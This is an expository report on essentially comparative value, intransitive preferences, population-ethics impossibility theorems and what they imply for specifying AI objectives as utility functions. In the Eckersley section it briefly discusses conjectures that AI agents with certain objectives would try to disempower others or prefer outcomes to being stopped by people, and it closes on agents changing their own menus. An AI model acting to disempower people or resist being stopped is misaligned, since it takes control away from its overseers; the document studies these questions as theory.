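# Essentially comparative values and representing AI objectives as utility functions

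## Comparative value, transitivity and utility functions

In the philosophy of value, the essentially comparative view holds that the factors relevant to an outcome's value can vary with the alternatives it is compared with. Its rival, the internal aspects view, holds that an outcome's value depends only on features of that outcome. The philosopher Larry Temkin named both views, and much of the debate about them concerns one possible consequence of the comparative view, a cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. This matters for artificial intelligence because engineers usually specify an AI system's objective as a utility function or a reward, which assigns one number to each outcome and so cannot represent such a cycle.

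*Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz, 2022) retells one of Temkin's everyday examples, in which there are three options: no fireplace for free, a moderately comfortable fireplace for $800, and a very comfortable one for $1,100. The extra comfort of the more expensive fireplace seems worth another $300, so it beats the cheaper one. The cheaper one seems worth $800, so it beats having no fireplace. But $1,100 seems too much to pay for any amount of fireside comfort, so having no fireplace beats the more expensive one.

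On the internal aspects view, at least one of these judgments must be wrong, because each option has a degree of goodness that doesn't depend on what it is compared with. On the essentially comparative view, all three could be right, because the size of the bill may be decisive when the alternative is to spend nothing but matter much less when the alternative is a slightly smaller bill.

In *Rethinking the Good*, a short guide to his 2012 book of the same name, Temkin (2014) illustrates the internal aspects view with numbers. An outcome might have 1,013 units of goodness or, if goodness is imprecise, somewhere between 1,003 and 1,023. One finds the number by considering the outcome alone and weighing its equality, its freedom, its people's welfare and whatever else matters. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, so A is better than C. Adding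 a third option does not affect how A compares with B, since it changes neither number.

Temkin thinks that many of the ideals people hold do not work like this. According to the Pareto principle, for example, one outcome is better than another containing the same people if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. The principle does not apply to outcomes that contain different people. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) explains that he considers any principle with this sort of limited scope essentially comparative, because it can be relevant to how one outcome compares with a second but not to how it compares with a third.

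His best-known argument is about pain. He has asked audiences around the world whether it is better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. He has also asked them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, and the other with sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture. He estimates that more than 95% prefer the shorter, slightly worse pain in the first question and the life with the extra mosquito bites in the second. Yet a long enough series of steps, each from one pain to a slightly milder but longer one, leads from the torture to the extra mosquito bites. The audiences judge that each step makes things worse, but that the end of the series is better than the beginning.

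Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now concludes only that transitivity and the two judgments about pain cannot all be true, and that each is hard to give up. The show of hands supports at most this weaker conclusion, because it is much better evidence of what people believe than of what is good, particularly when the lives in question are longer than anyone can imagine. Some philosophers, including John Broome, would not consider giving up transitivity, because they take it to be part of the meaning of "better than". Temkin replies that there is another sense of the phrase, in which A is better than B when there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A as more desirable. The meaning of the phrase does not settle whether betterness in this sense is transitive, because that depends on what the reasons are like.

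The distinction between the two views is easy to confuse with another. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, objects that Temkin conflates dependence on the alternatives to an outcome with dependence on how the outcome came about. Whether someone has a right to what they possess depends on history, for instance, but that history can count as part of the outcome. An objective that assigns one number to each outcome can therefore give great weight to the past, and it has trouble only when an outcome's value depends on the alternatives.

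### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry treats preference as a comparative attitude, in which an agent prefers A to B when it considers A more desirable or more choice-worthy. The menu is the set of options available in a given choice. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever it considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also considers A at least as good as C. A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

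A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. People have no such numbers to report. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* remarks that anyone who asks how many units of happiness a banana would bring will be laughed at. It is sensible to ask instead whether someone would prefer a banana to an apple, and enough answers to such questions are all one needs to build the numbers.

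When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a simple count gives a utility function. Each option's score is the number of options in the set that it is at least as good as, including itself. If hot coffee is better than lukewarm coffee, and lukewarm coffee is better than none, the scores are 3, 2 and 1.

This always works. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is at least as high as B's. If A is strictly better than B, A's count is higher, because it includes A itself and B's does not. Completeness means every pair is ranked, so a higher score always means a better option and an equal score always means an equally good one.

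The converse of the theorem also holds. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so any preferences that a utility function represents must be complete and transitive. Preferences over a finite set of options therefore have a utility function exactly when they meet both conditions.

The counting method fails when preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each option is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2. These equal scores represent a three-way tie, but the agent has three strict preferences. No other method of assigning numbers could represent these preferences either, since A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

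These utilities show only the order of the options, so the coffee scores could just as well be 100, 5 and 0. Order is not enough for choices under risk, because an agent that compares a sure thing with a gamble has to know how much better one outcome is than another. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms for preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. The first two are completeness and transitivity. Continuity says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence says that if A is better than B, then a gamble that offers A with some probability, and otherwise a third option, is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

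An agent whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms ranks lotteries as though it were maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. These utilities measure the strength of its preferences as well as their order, up to a choice of zero point and unit. Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, the second axiom, so the theorem does not apply to them.

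In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise a scalar reward, a single number it receives for a step or a response. If the reward depends only on the response, it ranks any set of responses completely and transitively, even if its designers' values are incomplete or intransitive. A reward function that also took the menu of available responses as an input would not have this limit, because it could give the same response different numbers when the alternatives differed.

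### Pair-relative and menu-relative value

How much of this is disturbed by comparative value depends on what an outcome's value is relative to. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* (2016), Handfield finds two claims in Temkin's descriptions of the view. The weaker claim is that no outcome has a degree of goodness determined by its intrinsic features alone. On this reading, value may be merely pair-relative: knowing which of A and B is better requires looking at both, but at nothing else. The stronger claim is that even the intrinsic features of A and B together don't determine which is better. Value is then menu-relative, and whether A is better than B can depend on what else is available.

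Pair-relative value need not produce cycles. Handfield shows this with an invented relation in which one object is "more fleepish" than another if it is at least two inches taller. Objects whose heights differ by less than two inches have no ranking. Among objects 10, 11, 12 and 14 inches tall, the 14-inch object is more fleepish than the 12-inch one, which is more fleepish than the 10-inch one. The 14-inch object is also more fleepish than the 10-inch one, as transitivity requires. But the 11-inch and 12-inch objects have no ranking, so the relation is incomplete.

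Handfield suspects that a pair-relative ranking must have something like this gap if it is to be transitive. If the ranking were both complete and transitive, one could construct a utility function for it, and the resulting number would serve as a degree of goodness. So someone who denies that outcomes have such degrees must apparently give up either completeness or transitivity. Handfield would give up completeness, partly because many philosophers already accept that some goods have no common measure. He does not regard the argument as decisive. It shows that a number would track the ranking, but not that the outcomes' own features explain the ranking, though a designer of objectives can use the number in either case.

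Another invented relation does produce a cycle. When the heights of two objects differ by two inches or more, the taller one is "more ertnog". When they differ by less, the heavier one is. Muñoz gives these measurements:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (inches) | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Mass (pounds) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A and B differ by only one inch, so mass determines the ranking and A ranks above B. B ranks above C for the same reason. But A and C differ by two inches, so height determines the ranking and C ranks above A. The fireplace example has much the same structure, with cost in place of height and comfort in place of mass.

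Which of two objects is more ertnog depends only on their heights and masses. A pairwise preference function, which takes two options and returns how strongly the first is preferred to the second, could therefore record the cycle without loss, but a utility function could not.

When value is menu-relative, A is better than B only given a certain menu. Handfield therefore holds the menu fixed when testing a ranking for transitivity. Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C, and A is better than C when all three are available, but C is better than A when only A and C are available. The agent's ranking of A and C reverses, but the ranking within each menu is transitive and has its own utility function. No single utility function represents both rankings unless the description of each outcome includes the menu, as the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has proposed.

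Temkin thinks this helps little, because practical reasoning uses verdicts from one menu when choosing from another. He imagines a buyer who has narrowed the choice to seven cars. The buyer test-drives two, discards the worse, compares the winner with the next, and finds the best car in six comparisons. This method works only if a car that lost to A cannot be better than a later car that beats A. Otherwise, the buyer would have no reason to discard the losing car. Temkin therefore says that people ordinarily rely on transitivity across menus. He expects that saving the axiom by saying it does not apply across such cases would create practical difficulties much like those of giving it up.

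Handfield thinks Temkin overrates this convenience. If a ranking is transitive within each menu, then any finite menu has at least one option that is no worse than the others, which the agent can defensibly pick. A cycle within the menu can leave no such option. Handfield also warns anyone who wants transitivity across menus that, if rankings shift this easily, the rule that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A may also fail across menus. He finds signs of this in Temkin's treatment of the Mere Addition Paradox, a puzzle about adding people to a population. An agent with menu-relative values has to keep track of which menu each judgment belongs to.

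Both have a point, and which point matters more depends on how whoever uses the judgments receives them. An agent that ranks the whole menu at once needs only the transitivity within a menu that Handfield offers. The car buyer is worse off, because all six comparisons come from menus of two and a cycle needs at least three options. Transitivity within each menu therefore doesn't constrain how the six verdicts fit together. AI developers who collect human judgments on two responses at a time are in the same position.

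### Cycles from fixed scores

Muñoz argues that cycles can arise even when the relevant factor stays the same for every pair, unlike in the ertnog case, where it changes from pair to pair. He points out that inferring transitivity from internal value takes three assumptions: a thing is better when it has the higher value, its value stays the same whatever it is compared with, and values are ordered like numbers on a ruler. The first two are enough to make a view an internal aspects view, but they do not guarantee transitivity without the third. A value could have several parts, just as a restaurant review might give four stars for price and five for taste.

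His illustration compares the work of three imaginary philosophers:

| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Adding up each row gives 11, 7 and 3, which puts Dina first and Fumi last. Suppose instead that one body of work is better than another when it is better on most dimensions. Then Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. The result is a cycle, even though the scores are the same and each dimension counts equally in every comparison. This is the paradox of majority voting, with dimensions of value in place of voters.

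Temkin once described three dice that behave similarly. Die A has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, die B has 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, and die C has 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. The faces stay the same in every comparison, but A is favoured over B at odds of 6 to 5, B over C at 14 to 13, and C over A at 6 to 5.

Majority rule is a poor theory of value, as Muñoz admits, because it ignores how much better one thing is than another. Fumi's work would beat Dina's even if Dina's were a million times deeper. But Muñoz only needs the rule to show that the combination is possible. More plausible rules can show this too, and Muñoz would count the rule in the fireplace case among them, since cost and comfort are fixed features of each option and a large difference in cost makes comfort irrelevant. Handfield classifies similar cases differently. He holds that an object has no intrinsic degree of ertnog-ness, whereas for Muñoz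 it has a fixed score with two parts. Majority rule is the cleaner example because it gives every dimension the same role in every comparison.

Persson, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”* (2014), had already argued that internal value could fail to be transitive. Temkin objected that if X and Z differ in value and Y has one fixed value, then Y can be exactly as good as X or exactly as good as Z, but not both. This is a good objection to a chain of ties, but it doesn't apply to the case of the three philosophers, because no two of their scores are the same.

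One can also translate in the opposite direction. Muñoz notes that for any cycle produced by fixed scores on several dimensions, there is a comparative theory with the same verdicts. It gives the winner of each pair a value of 1 and the loser 0, so a thing's value can change from pair to pair. Broome holds that two theories that agree on every comparison are the same theory. Muñoz suspects that such theories can differ, because a theory of value should have one dimension for each distinct way in which a thing can be good, but he allows that he may be wrong. This disagreement does not affect the choice of an AI system's objective, because a cycle rules out a utility function whatever its source. Comparative value does not entail cycles and is not required for them.

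Records of actual choices may show A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. This pattern may reflect a cycle in one person's values, but it can also come from pooling the answers of people who disagree, from noise in the answers of someone whose preferences are transitive, or from having to choose between incommensurable options. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) define two options as incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

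## Choosing between populations: the Mere Addition Paradox as an objective function

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known puzzle is the Mere Addition Paradox, which Derek Parfit introduced in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. It concerns three populations:

| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
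| A | 100 people at 100 |
| A+ | The same 100 people at 100, and another 100 at 40 |
| B | The same 200 people as in A+, all at 75 |

The numbers measure how well each person's whole life goes, and any life above zero is worth living. The extra people in A+ have no effect on the original 100, hence the name "mere addition".

Temkin compares these populations two at a time. Handfield reports that Temkin judges A better than B, B better than A+, and A+ at least as good as A. These judgments violate transitivity, which would require A to be better than A+.

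The reasons differ from pair to pair. B is better than A+ because the same 200 people exist in both, and B gives 100 of them 35 more units each, takes 25 units from each of the others, and removes the inequality. When the alternative is A, the comparative view does not count the inequality in A+ against it. Temkin explains, in a passage that Dancy quotes, that the worse-off people would not be better off without A+, because they would not exist. A is better than B because B makes the original people worse off for the sake of people who would otherwise never have lived.

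All three judgments follow from what Temkin calls the Narrow Person-Affecting View. This view compares outcomes by how well off they make the people who will exist in any case. People whose existence depends on the choice count only if an outcome harms them, and an outcome harms such a person only if that same person would be better off in another available outcome. When the options are A and B, the original people lose 25 units each in B and B harms nobody else, so A is better. When the options are A and A+, the original people fare equally well and A+ harms nobody, so the two are equally good. When the options are A+ and B, all 200 people exist either way and B gives them more total welfare, so B is better.

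If all three populations are available, A+ does harm the extra people, since each of them would have 35 more units in B. Adding up how far everyone falls short of the best they could have had gives a shortfall of zero in A, 2,500 in B and 3,500 in A+, so the ranking is A, B, A+. This ranking is transitive, but A now beats A+, although they tied as a pair. If the original people were at 101 in A+, A+ would beat A as a pair but lose to it once B was available, which is the kind of reversal Handfield warns of.

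The history of A+ cannot reconcile the three judgments. Dancy considers the view that inequality is not bad when it arises from adding people, but A+ has the same history whatever the alternative, so its value would be the same in every comparison.

### What a single number gives up

A utility function must put the three populations in one order, so it has to give up at least one of the judgments. Different formulas give up different ones:

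| Objective | A | A+ | B | Order, best first | Judgment given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 | B, A+, A | A is better than B |
| Average welfare | 100 | 70 | 75 | A, B, A+ | A+ is no worse than A |
| Sum of cubed welfare (millions) | 100 | 106.4 | 84.4 | A+, A, B | B is better than A+ |

A system that maximises total welfare will accept almost any fall in the quality of life if enough people come into existence. It ranks 10,001 people at welfare 1 above population A. This leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

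Average welfare avoids this, but it counts the extra people in A+ as a loss even though their lives are worth living and they make nobody else worse off. It can even favour adding a miserable life over adding lives worth living. Adding 100 people at 40 to population A lowers the average to 70, while adding one person at −100 lowers it only to about 98. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, calls results like this Sadistic Conclusions.

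An objective that does not rank B above A+ has to favour people who are already well off. Cubing each person's welfare before adding does this, because an extra unit then counts for more the higher the person's welfare already is. Maximax is more extreme and counts only the best-off person's welfare, so A and A+ both score 100 and B scores 75. Either way, the system would refuse to take 25 units each from 100 well-off people to give 35 units each to 100 people who have less, which few people would want from a public authority. Cubing also fails to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since slightly more than 100 million people at welfare 1 would still beat population A.

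A compromise can do worse than any of these. Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed, subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 45, A scores 5,500, A+ scores 5,000 and B scores 6,000. The resulting order, B, A, A+, contradicts two of the judgments. Critical levels below 40 give the same order as total welfare, and at exactly 40, A and A+ tie behind B. Levels above 50 give the same order as average welfare.

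### From three populations to a theorem

The trouble does not come from this choice of numbers. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems in which plausible general conditions on the ranking of populations turn out to be incompatible. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius showed that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and satisfies three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies this work to AI and also presents a simpler theorem of Arrhenius's with four conditions:

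- **Quality:** at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition:** raising everyone's welfare and adding lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** for any well-off group, and any two lower levels of welfare, there is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone at the middle level would be at least as good.
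- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

To see how they form a cycle, suppose that A, with its 100 people at 100, is a population of the kind that Quality describes, and that welfare levels from 1 to 3 count as very low. Raising the 100 people to 101 and adding a million people at 1 gives a population that is no worse than A, by Dominance Addition. If a million people are enough for Inequality Aversion, putting everyone at 2 is at least as good as this unequal population. Putting everyone at 3 is better than putting everyone at 2, by Egalitarian Dominance. But by Quality, A is at least as good as the population with everyone at 3. The comparisons therefore lead from A back to A, even though the step from 2 to 3 is a strict improvement.

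Eckersley's general definition of a cyclic theorem writes every link as "at least as good as", so a ranking on which all the populations were equally good would satisfy it. Egalitarian Dominance rules out such a tie by making one link strict.

### Eckersley's case against strict objectives

Peter Eckersley, then at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, concluded that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He had in mind autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice, and software that helps allocate doctors' time or laboratory tests. Governments already make similar decisions using single measures, such as the quality-adjusted life year in Britain's National Health Service, and the theorems apply to those measures too.

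Eckersley considers several ways to avoid the paradox. An objective that the system learns from people, instead of one a developer writes down, must still violate one of the conditions if it gives a complete ranking, and the people who supply the feedback may reproduce the cycle in their own pairwise choices. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't solve the problem either, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant in a much larger one.

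Another response is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is among the best candidates for revision. Revising it would remove the conflict between the three populations, but it would not settle population ethics, because *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) proves a similar theorem that replaces avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition. Eckersley's objection is partly political. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one answer into a system when there is so much uncertainty and so little consensus about which condition to give up.

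Eckersley would use uncertain objectives instead, either a ranking with gaps or a probability distribution over rankings. But the system still needs a way to decide what to do when it is uncertain. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good or do research to break the tie, and he admits that none of these is ideal. If population A is the status quo, a system that does nothing when in doubt will always keep it, just as a system that maximised average welfare would. Eckersley's argument therefore works best where a competent person can take over the decision.

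He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and the second faces an obvious objection, since an agent could be undecided between A, A+ and B and still prefer all three to whatever would happen if people stopped it.

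### How much a partial order must leave undecided

A partial order is a transitive ranking that can leave some pairs undecided. Eckersley proves that if a partial order doesn't reverse any link of a cycle, it must leave at least two of the links undecided.

Suppose the conditions require W₁ to be at least as good as W₂, W₂ to be at least as good as W₃, and so on to Wₙ, and also require Wₙ to be at least as good as W₁. Suppose also that the ranking leaves only this last link undecided. All the other links hold, so by transitivity W₁ is at least as good as Wₙ. The ranking therefore does decide between W₁ and Wₙ, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to any other link, because one can start counting anywhere in the cycle. The ranking also cannot decide every link, because a transitive ranking cannot contain a cycle with a strict link.

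Being unsure whether A+ is at least as good as A is therefore not enough to resolve the paradox. If a ranking places A above B and B above A+, it must also place A above A+, which contradicts the remaining judgment that A+ is at least as good as A.

Leaving two of the three comparisons undecided is enough to avoid the paradox. Eckersley mentions a theory of Broome's on which the neutral level, the welfare at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse, is vague. In a simple version, the neutral level could be anything from 30 to 60, and one population is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in that range. A+ and B are the same size, so B scores 1,000 more than A+ at every level. Both score higher than A at a level of 30 and lower at 60. B is therefore better than A+, and A is unranked against both.

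The number of undecided pairs grows with the length of the cycle. Leaving two links undecided cuts a cycle into two chains, and no member of one chain can rank above or below any member of the other, because transitivity would then decide one of those links. A cycle of n outcomes therefore has at least n − 1 undecided pairs. The minimum is two for Parfit's populations, three for the four-condition theorem, and 999 for a series of a thousand pains like Temkin's.

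Late in his life, Parfit proposed something like a partial order. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), describes Parfit's suggestion that B is not better than A+ but only "imprecisely equally good", because B has more welfare and more equality but its best lives are slightly worse. By Eckersley's theorem, this one gap in the ordering would not be enough for the three populations. But Parfit had in mind a longer sequence, from A down to a population with lives barely worth living, in which the same kind of gap occurs many times.

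Arrhenius doubts the gaps exist. In Parfit's example, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 while everyone else rises from 95 to 99. The best things in life could improve for the second group by more than they decline for the first, in which case no values seem to conflict. The objection is strong because a designer who adds a gap wherever one would block a paradox needs an independent reason to think the comparison is hard.

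### Probabilities over rankings

Eckersley's other proposal keeps every ranking complete but makes the system uncertain which is correct. The system might assign one probability to the ranking by total welfare and another to the ranking by average welfare. He shows that when n conditions form a cycle, any such distribution gives at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

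There is a short proof. Every complete, transitive ranking breaks at least one link, so the expected number of broken links is at least 1. That expected number is also the sum of the probabilities that each link is broken:

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≥ 1

If all n probabilities were below 1/n, they would add up to less than 1, so at least one must be 1/n or more. Eckersley reaches the same bound with a longer argument. In a transitive ranking, x₁ can beat x₃ only if x₁ beats x₂ or x₂ beats x₃, which limits the probabilities that different pairs can have together. The largest chance of a violation is then lowest when every link holds with probability (n − 1)/n.

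The three objectives in the table above reach this limit exactly. Each violates a different one of Temkin's three judgments and satisfies the other two, so a system that gives each ranking a probability of one third gives each judgment a probability of two thirds. A system that assigns probabilities to rankings cannot be 90% confident in all three judgments. A neural network could output 90% for each, but as Eckersley points out, those figures would not be probabilities over any well-defined ranking.

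The system's choices can be intransitive even if every ranking is transitive. If it picks whichever of two options is more likely to be better, it will choose A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. This is the majority voting paradox again, with moral theories in place of voters. Eckersley suggests that in such cases the system should take the option most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If all three populations are available, each has a one-third chance of being best, so the system would ask for supervision.

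The bound is also weak for long cycles. A system could be 99.9% confident in every link of a thousand-link cycle. The theorem therefore requires considerable doubt about Parfit's three populations but very little about each step in Temkin's series of pains.

### Is an undecided verdict a comparative one?

A partial order gives up completeness to keep transitivity. It still cannot satisfy the original conditions, because the proof of Arrhenius's 1999 theorem assumes transitivity but not completeness. If a condition requires one population to be at least as good as another, leaving the pair undecided does not fully satisfy it. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction". Less is lost in Parfit's version, which requires only that A+ is not worse than A, because an undecided pair fully meets that requirement. Under this version, with a critical level between 30 and 60, the ranking fails to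 deliver only the judgment that A is better than B.

Handfield thinks incompleteness is an acceptable drawback. He notes that many philosophers already accept incommensurable values, and that if value depends on human responses or reasoning, the limits of human cognition may well leave gaps in the ranking. He also thinks the strongest case for completeness rests on implausible theories that derive preferences from choices. Some philosophers have interpreted Temkin's series of pains as showing incommensurability or indeterminacy instead of a cycle. An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself from exploitation with a rule such as keeping what it has, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences would probably have to choose against its preferences to do the same.

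Temkin would probably reply that this misdescribes the judgments. Someone can prefer A to B without feeling torn. They may think that the interests of the original 100 people settle the choice between A and B, and that the interests of all 200 settle the choice between A+ and B. Using a gap would represent them as hesitant, even though the comparative view gives a definite verdict and a reason for it.

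Temkin's account describes comparative values better than a partial order does. The ranking with a vague critical level, for example, contains only the comparisons on which a set of ordinary utility functions agree, and each of those functions gives an outcome the same value whatever the alternatives are. But a partial order has an advantage when the system has to choose. With all three populations available, the partial order rules out A+, because B is better, and leaves A and B. Keeping all three of Temkin's judgments, in their strict form, would rule out all three populations.

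Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, makes this point against those who would give up transitivity. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, then in a cycle every available act is wrong. One could accept this as a genuine moral dilemma, or say that morality gives no guidance in such cases, but Arrhenius finds neither option satisfactory. He also argues that the paradox returns when one states the conditions directly in terms of right and wrong action, without assuming that betterness is transitive.

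More recent work on AI safety uses incomplete preferences for other purposes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a game in which an AI assistant learns what a person wants from the person's choices. It shows that a person who has to choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently on different occasions, and the assistant will then mistake them for someone who is not fully rational. The paper therefore proposes dropping the assumption that the person's preferences are complete. For the separate problem of designing an agent that lets people shut it down, the paper instead gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks.

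## Allocating medical help: utility that depends on the menu

Spectrum arguments, such as Temkin's series of pains from torture to mosquito bites, suggest that comparative value matters even in choices that don't affect who will exist. The options in the Mere Addition Paradox contain different people, but spectrum arguments produce cycles even when the population stays the same. Temkin credits the philosopher Stuart Rachels with the first spectrum argument. Because some readers find the very long lives in the series of pains implausible, Temkin also has versions in which many people live at the same time.

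*Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve, 2013) describes a series of options for giving medical help. The first option cures one young person of a terminal illness. The second cures a larger number of people of something slightly less bad, such as quadriplegia. Each later option cures more people of a slightly smaller harm, and the last cures a vast number of headaches. Each option seems better than the one before it, but saving the young person's life seems better than curing any number of headaches.

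Temkin derives these judgments from two principles. The First Standard View, which supports each step, holds that it is generally better to give a smaller benefit to more people if there are sufficiently many more of them and neither the benefits nor the people's starting points differ too much. The Second Standard View, which supports the comparison between the two ends, holds that giving a sufficiently large benefit to relatively few people is better than giving a sufficiently small one to virtually any number of similar people. Temkin thinks the principles are compatible on the essentially comparative view, because how much the number of people matters can depend on which benefits are being compared.

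Voorhoeve points out that words like "sufficiently" and "virtually any number" are too vague to deduce the cycle from the principles. Deducing it would require a blunter claim, such as that curing one terminal illness is better than curing any number of headaches. It is also unclear that most people accept both principles. Temkin's show of hands was about one person's pain. The only relevant study of the many-person case that Voorhoeve knows of, by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, found that a minority of respondents endorsed both of the judgments that produce the cycle. People also tend to undervalue saving large numbers from harm, which is a reason to distrust their reaction to billions of headaches.

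Voorhoeve is more critical of the series of pains. Neighbouring pains in the series are almost equally intense but last for very different times, so people attend mostly to duration, whereas they attend mostly to intensity when they compare torture with mosquito bites. At least one of the judgments is therefore suspect. Temkin replies by asking whether Voorhoeve would choose a pain of −596 for four years over a pain of −597 for two. But if each step reduces the pain by one unit and doubles its length, the series ends with a mild pain that lasts longer than the age of the universe. A series that fits into a human life needs larger drops in intensity, and it is more plausible that people misjudge one of those.

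The medical series doesn't require long lives, and several philosophers who have thought hard about such cases, including Frances Kamm and Michael Otsuka, share Temkin's judgments about it. Voorhoeve therefore looks for a moral view that would justify those judgments.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve calls the resulting view Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and claims compete when no option satisfies them all. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

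Aggregate Relevant Claims combines two ways of valuing people equally. On the first, satisfying a thousand equal claims is a thousand times as important as satisfying one. On the second, we imagine being each person in turn, consider what that person stands to lose, and conclude that the strongest individual claim matters most. The view adds claims together, but only as long as the result doesn't depart too far from what matters most on the second approach.

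Voorhoeve's example has three options:

- save one young person from a terminal illness;
- save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment;
- save several billion people from a very slight impairment.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person has a claim of strength 100, 10,000 people each have a claim of strength 20, and three billion people each have a claim of strength 3. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. If the choice is between the one person and the 10,000, the weaker claims are relevant and add up to 200,000, so we should help the 10,000. If it is between the 10,000 and the billions, the claims of the billions are relevant, because 3 is more than a tenth of 20, and they add up to nine billion, so we should help the billions. But if it is between the one person and the billions, the claims of the billions are irrelevant,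 because 3 is less than a tenth of 100, so we should save the one person.

These three choices form a cycle, but the view gives a definite answer when all three options are available. The dying person's claim makes the billions' claims irrelevant but leaves those of the 10,000 relevant, so one should help the 10,000. Whether to help the 10,000 or the billions therefore depends on whether saving the dying person is an option, even though one does not save that person in either case.

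### Putting relevance into the outcome

Voorhoeve argues that this pattern does not violate transitivity, because helping the billions when their claims are relevant is a different outcome from helping them when their claims are irrelevant. A test of whether a moral view is consistent should distinguish outcomes by whatever features that view treats as grounds for choice, and relevance is one of those features.

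Once the descriptions include whether the claims are relevant, a utility function can represent all the choices. It assigns 4 to helping the billions when their claims are relevant, 3 to helping the 10,000, 2 to saving the one, and 1 to helping the billions when their claims are irrelevant.

| Menu | Save the one | Help the 10,000 | Help the billions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one or the 10,000 | 2 | 3 | – | The 10,000 |
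| The 10,000 or the billions | – | 3 | 4 | The billions |
| The one or the billions | 2 | – | 1 | The one |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 1 | The 10,000 |

Any other numbers in the same order would also work. The second menu requires relevant help for the billions to score higher than helping the 10,000. The first requires helping the 10,000 to score higher than saving the one, and the third requires saving the one to score higher than irrelevant help for the billions.

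This reading assumes that the choices track how good the outcomes are. Kamm has suggested instead that helping the billions would be disrespectful to the dying person, who has far more at stake than anyone else. The choices could then be cyclic without betterness being cyclic, because respect could require choosing an outcome that was not the best. The utility function needs the first reading, so either ignoring the dying person's claim must make the outcome itself worse, or satisfying relevant claims must be more valuable than satisfying any number of irrelevant ones.

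Handfield finds the proposal attractive but objects that it begs the question against the comparative view, because each redescribed outcome could have its value independently of the alternatives. Voorhoeve can reply that the value still depends on the alternatives, since nobody can tell whether the billions' claims are relevant without knowing what else is possible. Both points hold for someone designing an objective, because the function assigns one number to each redescribed outcome, but the system has to check the whole menu to identify that outcome.

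### The incentive to change the menu

Voorhoeve does not discuss agents that can alter their own menus, so the derivation below from the four numbers is this report's own.

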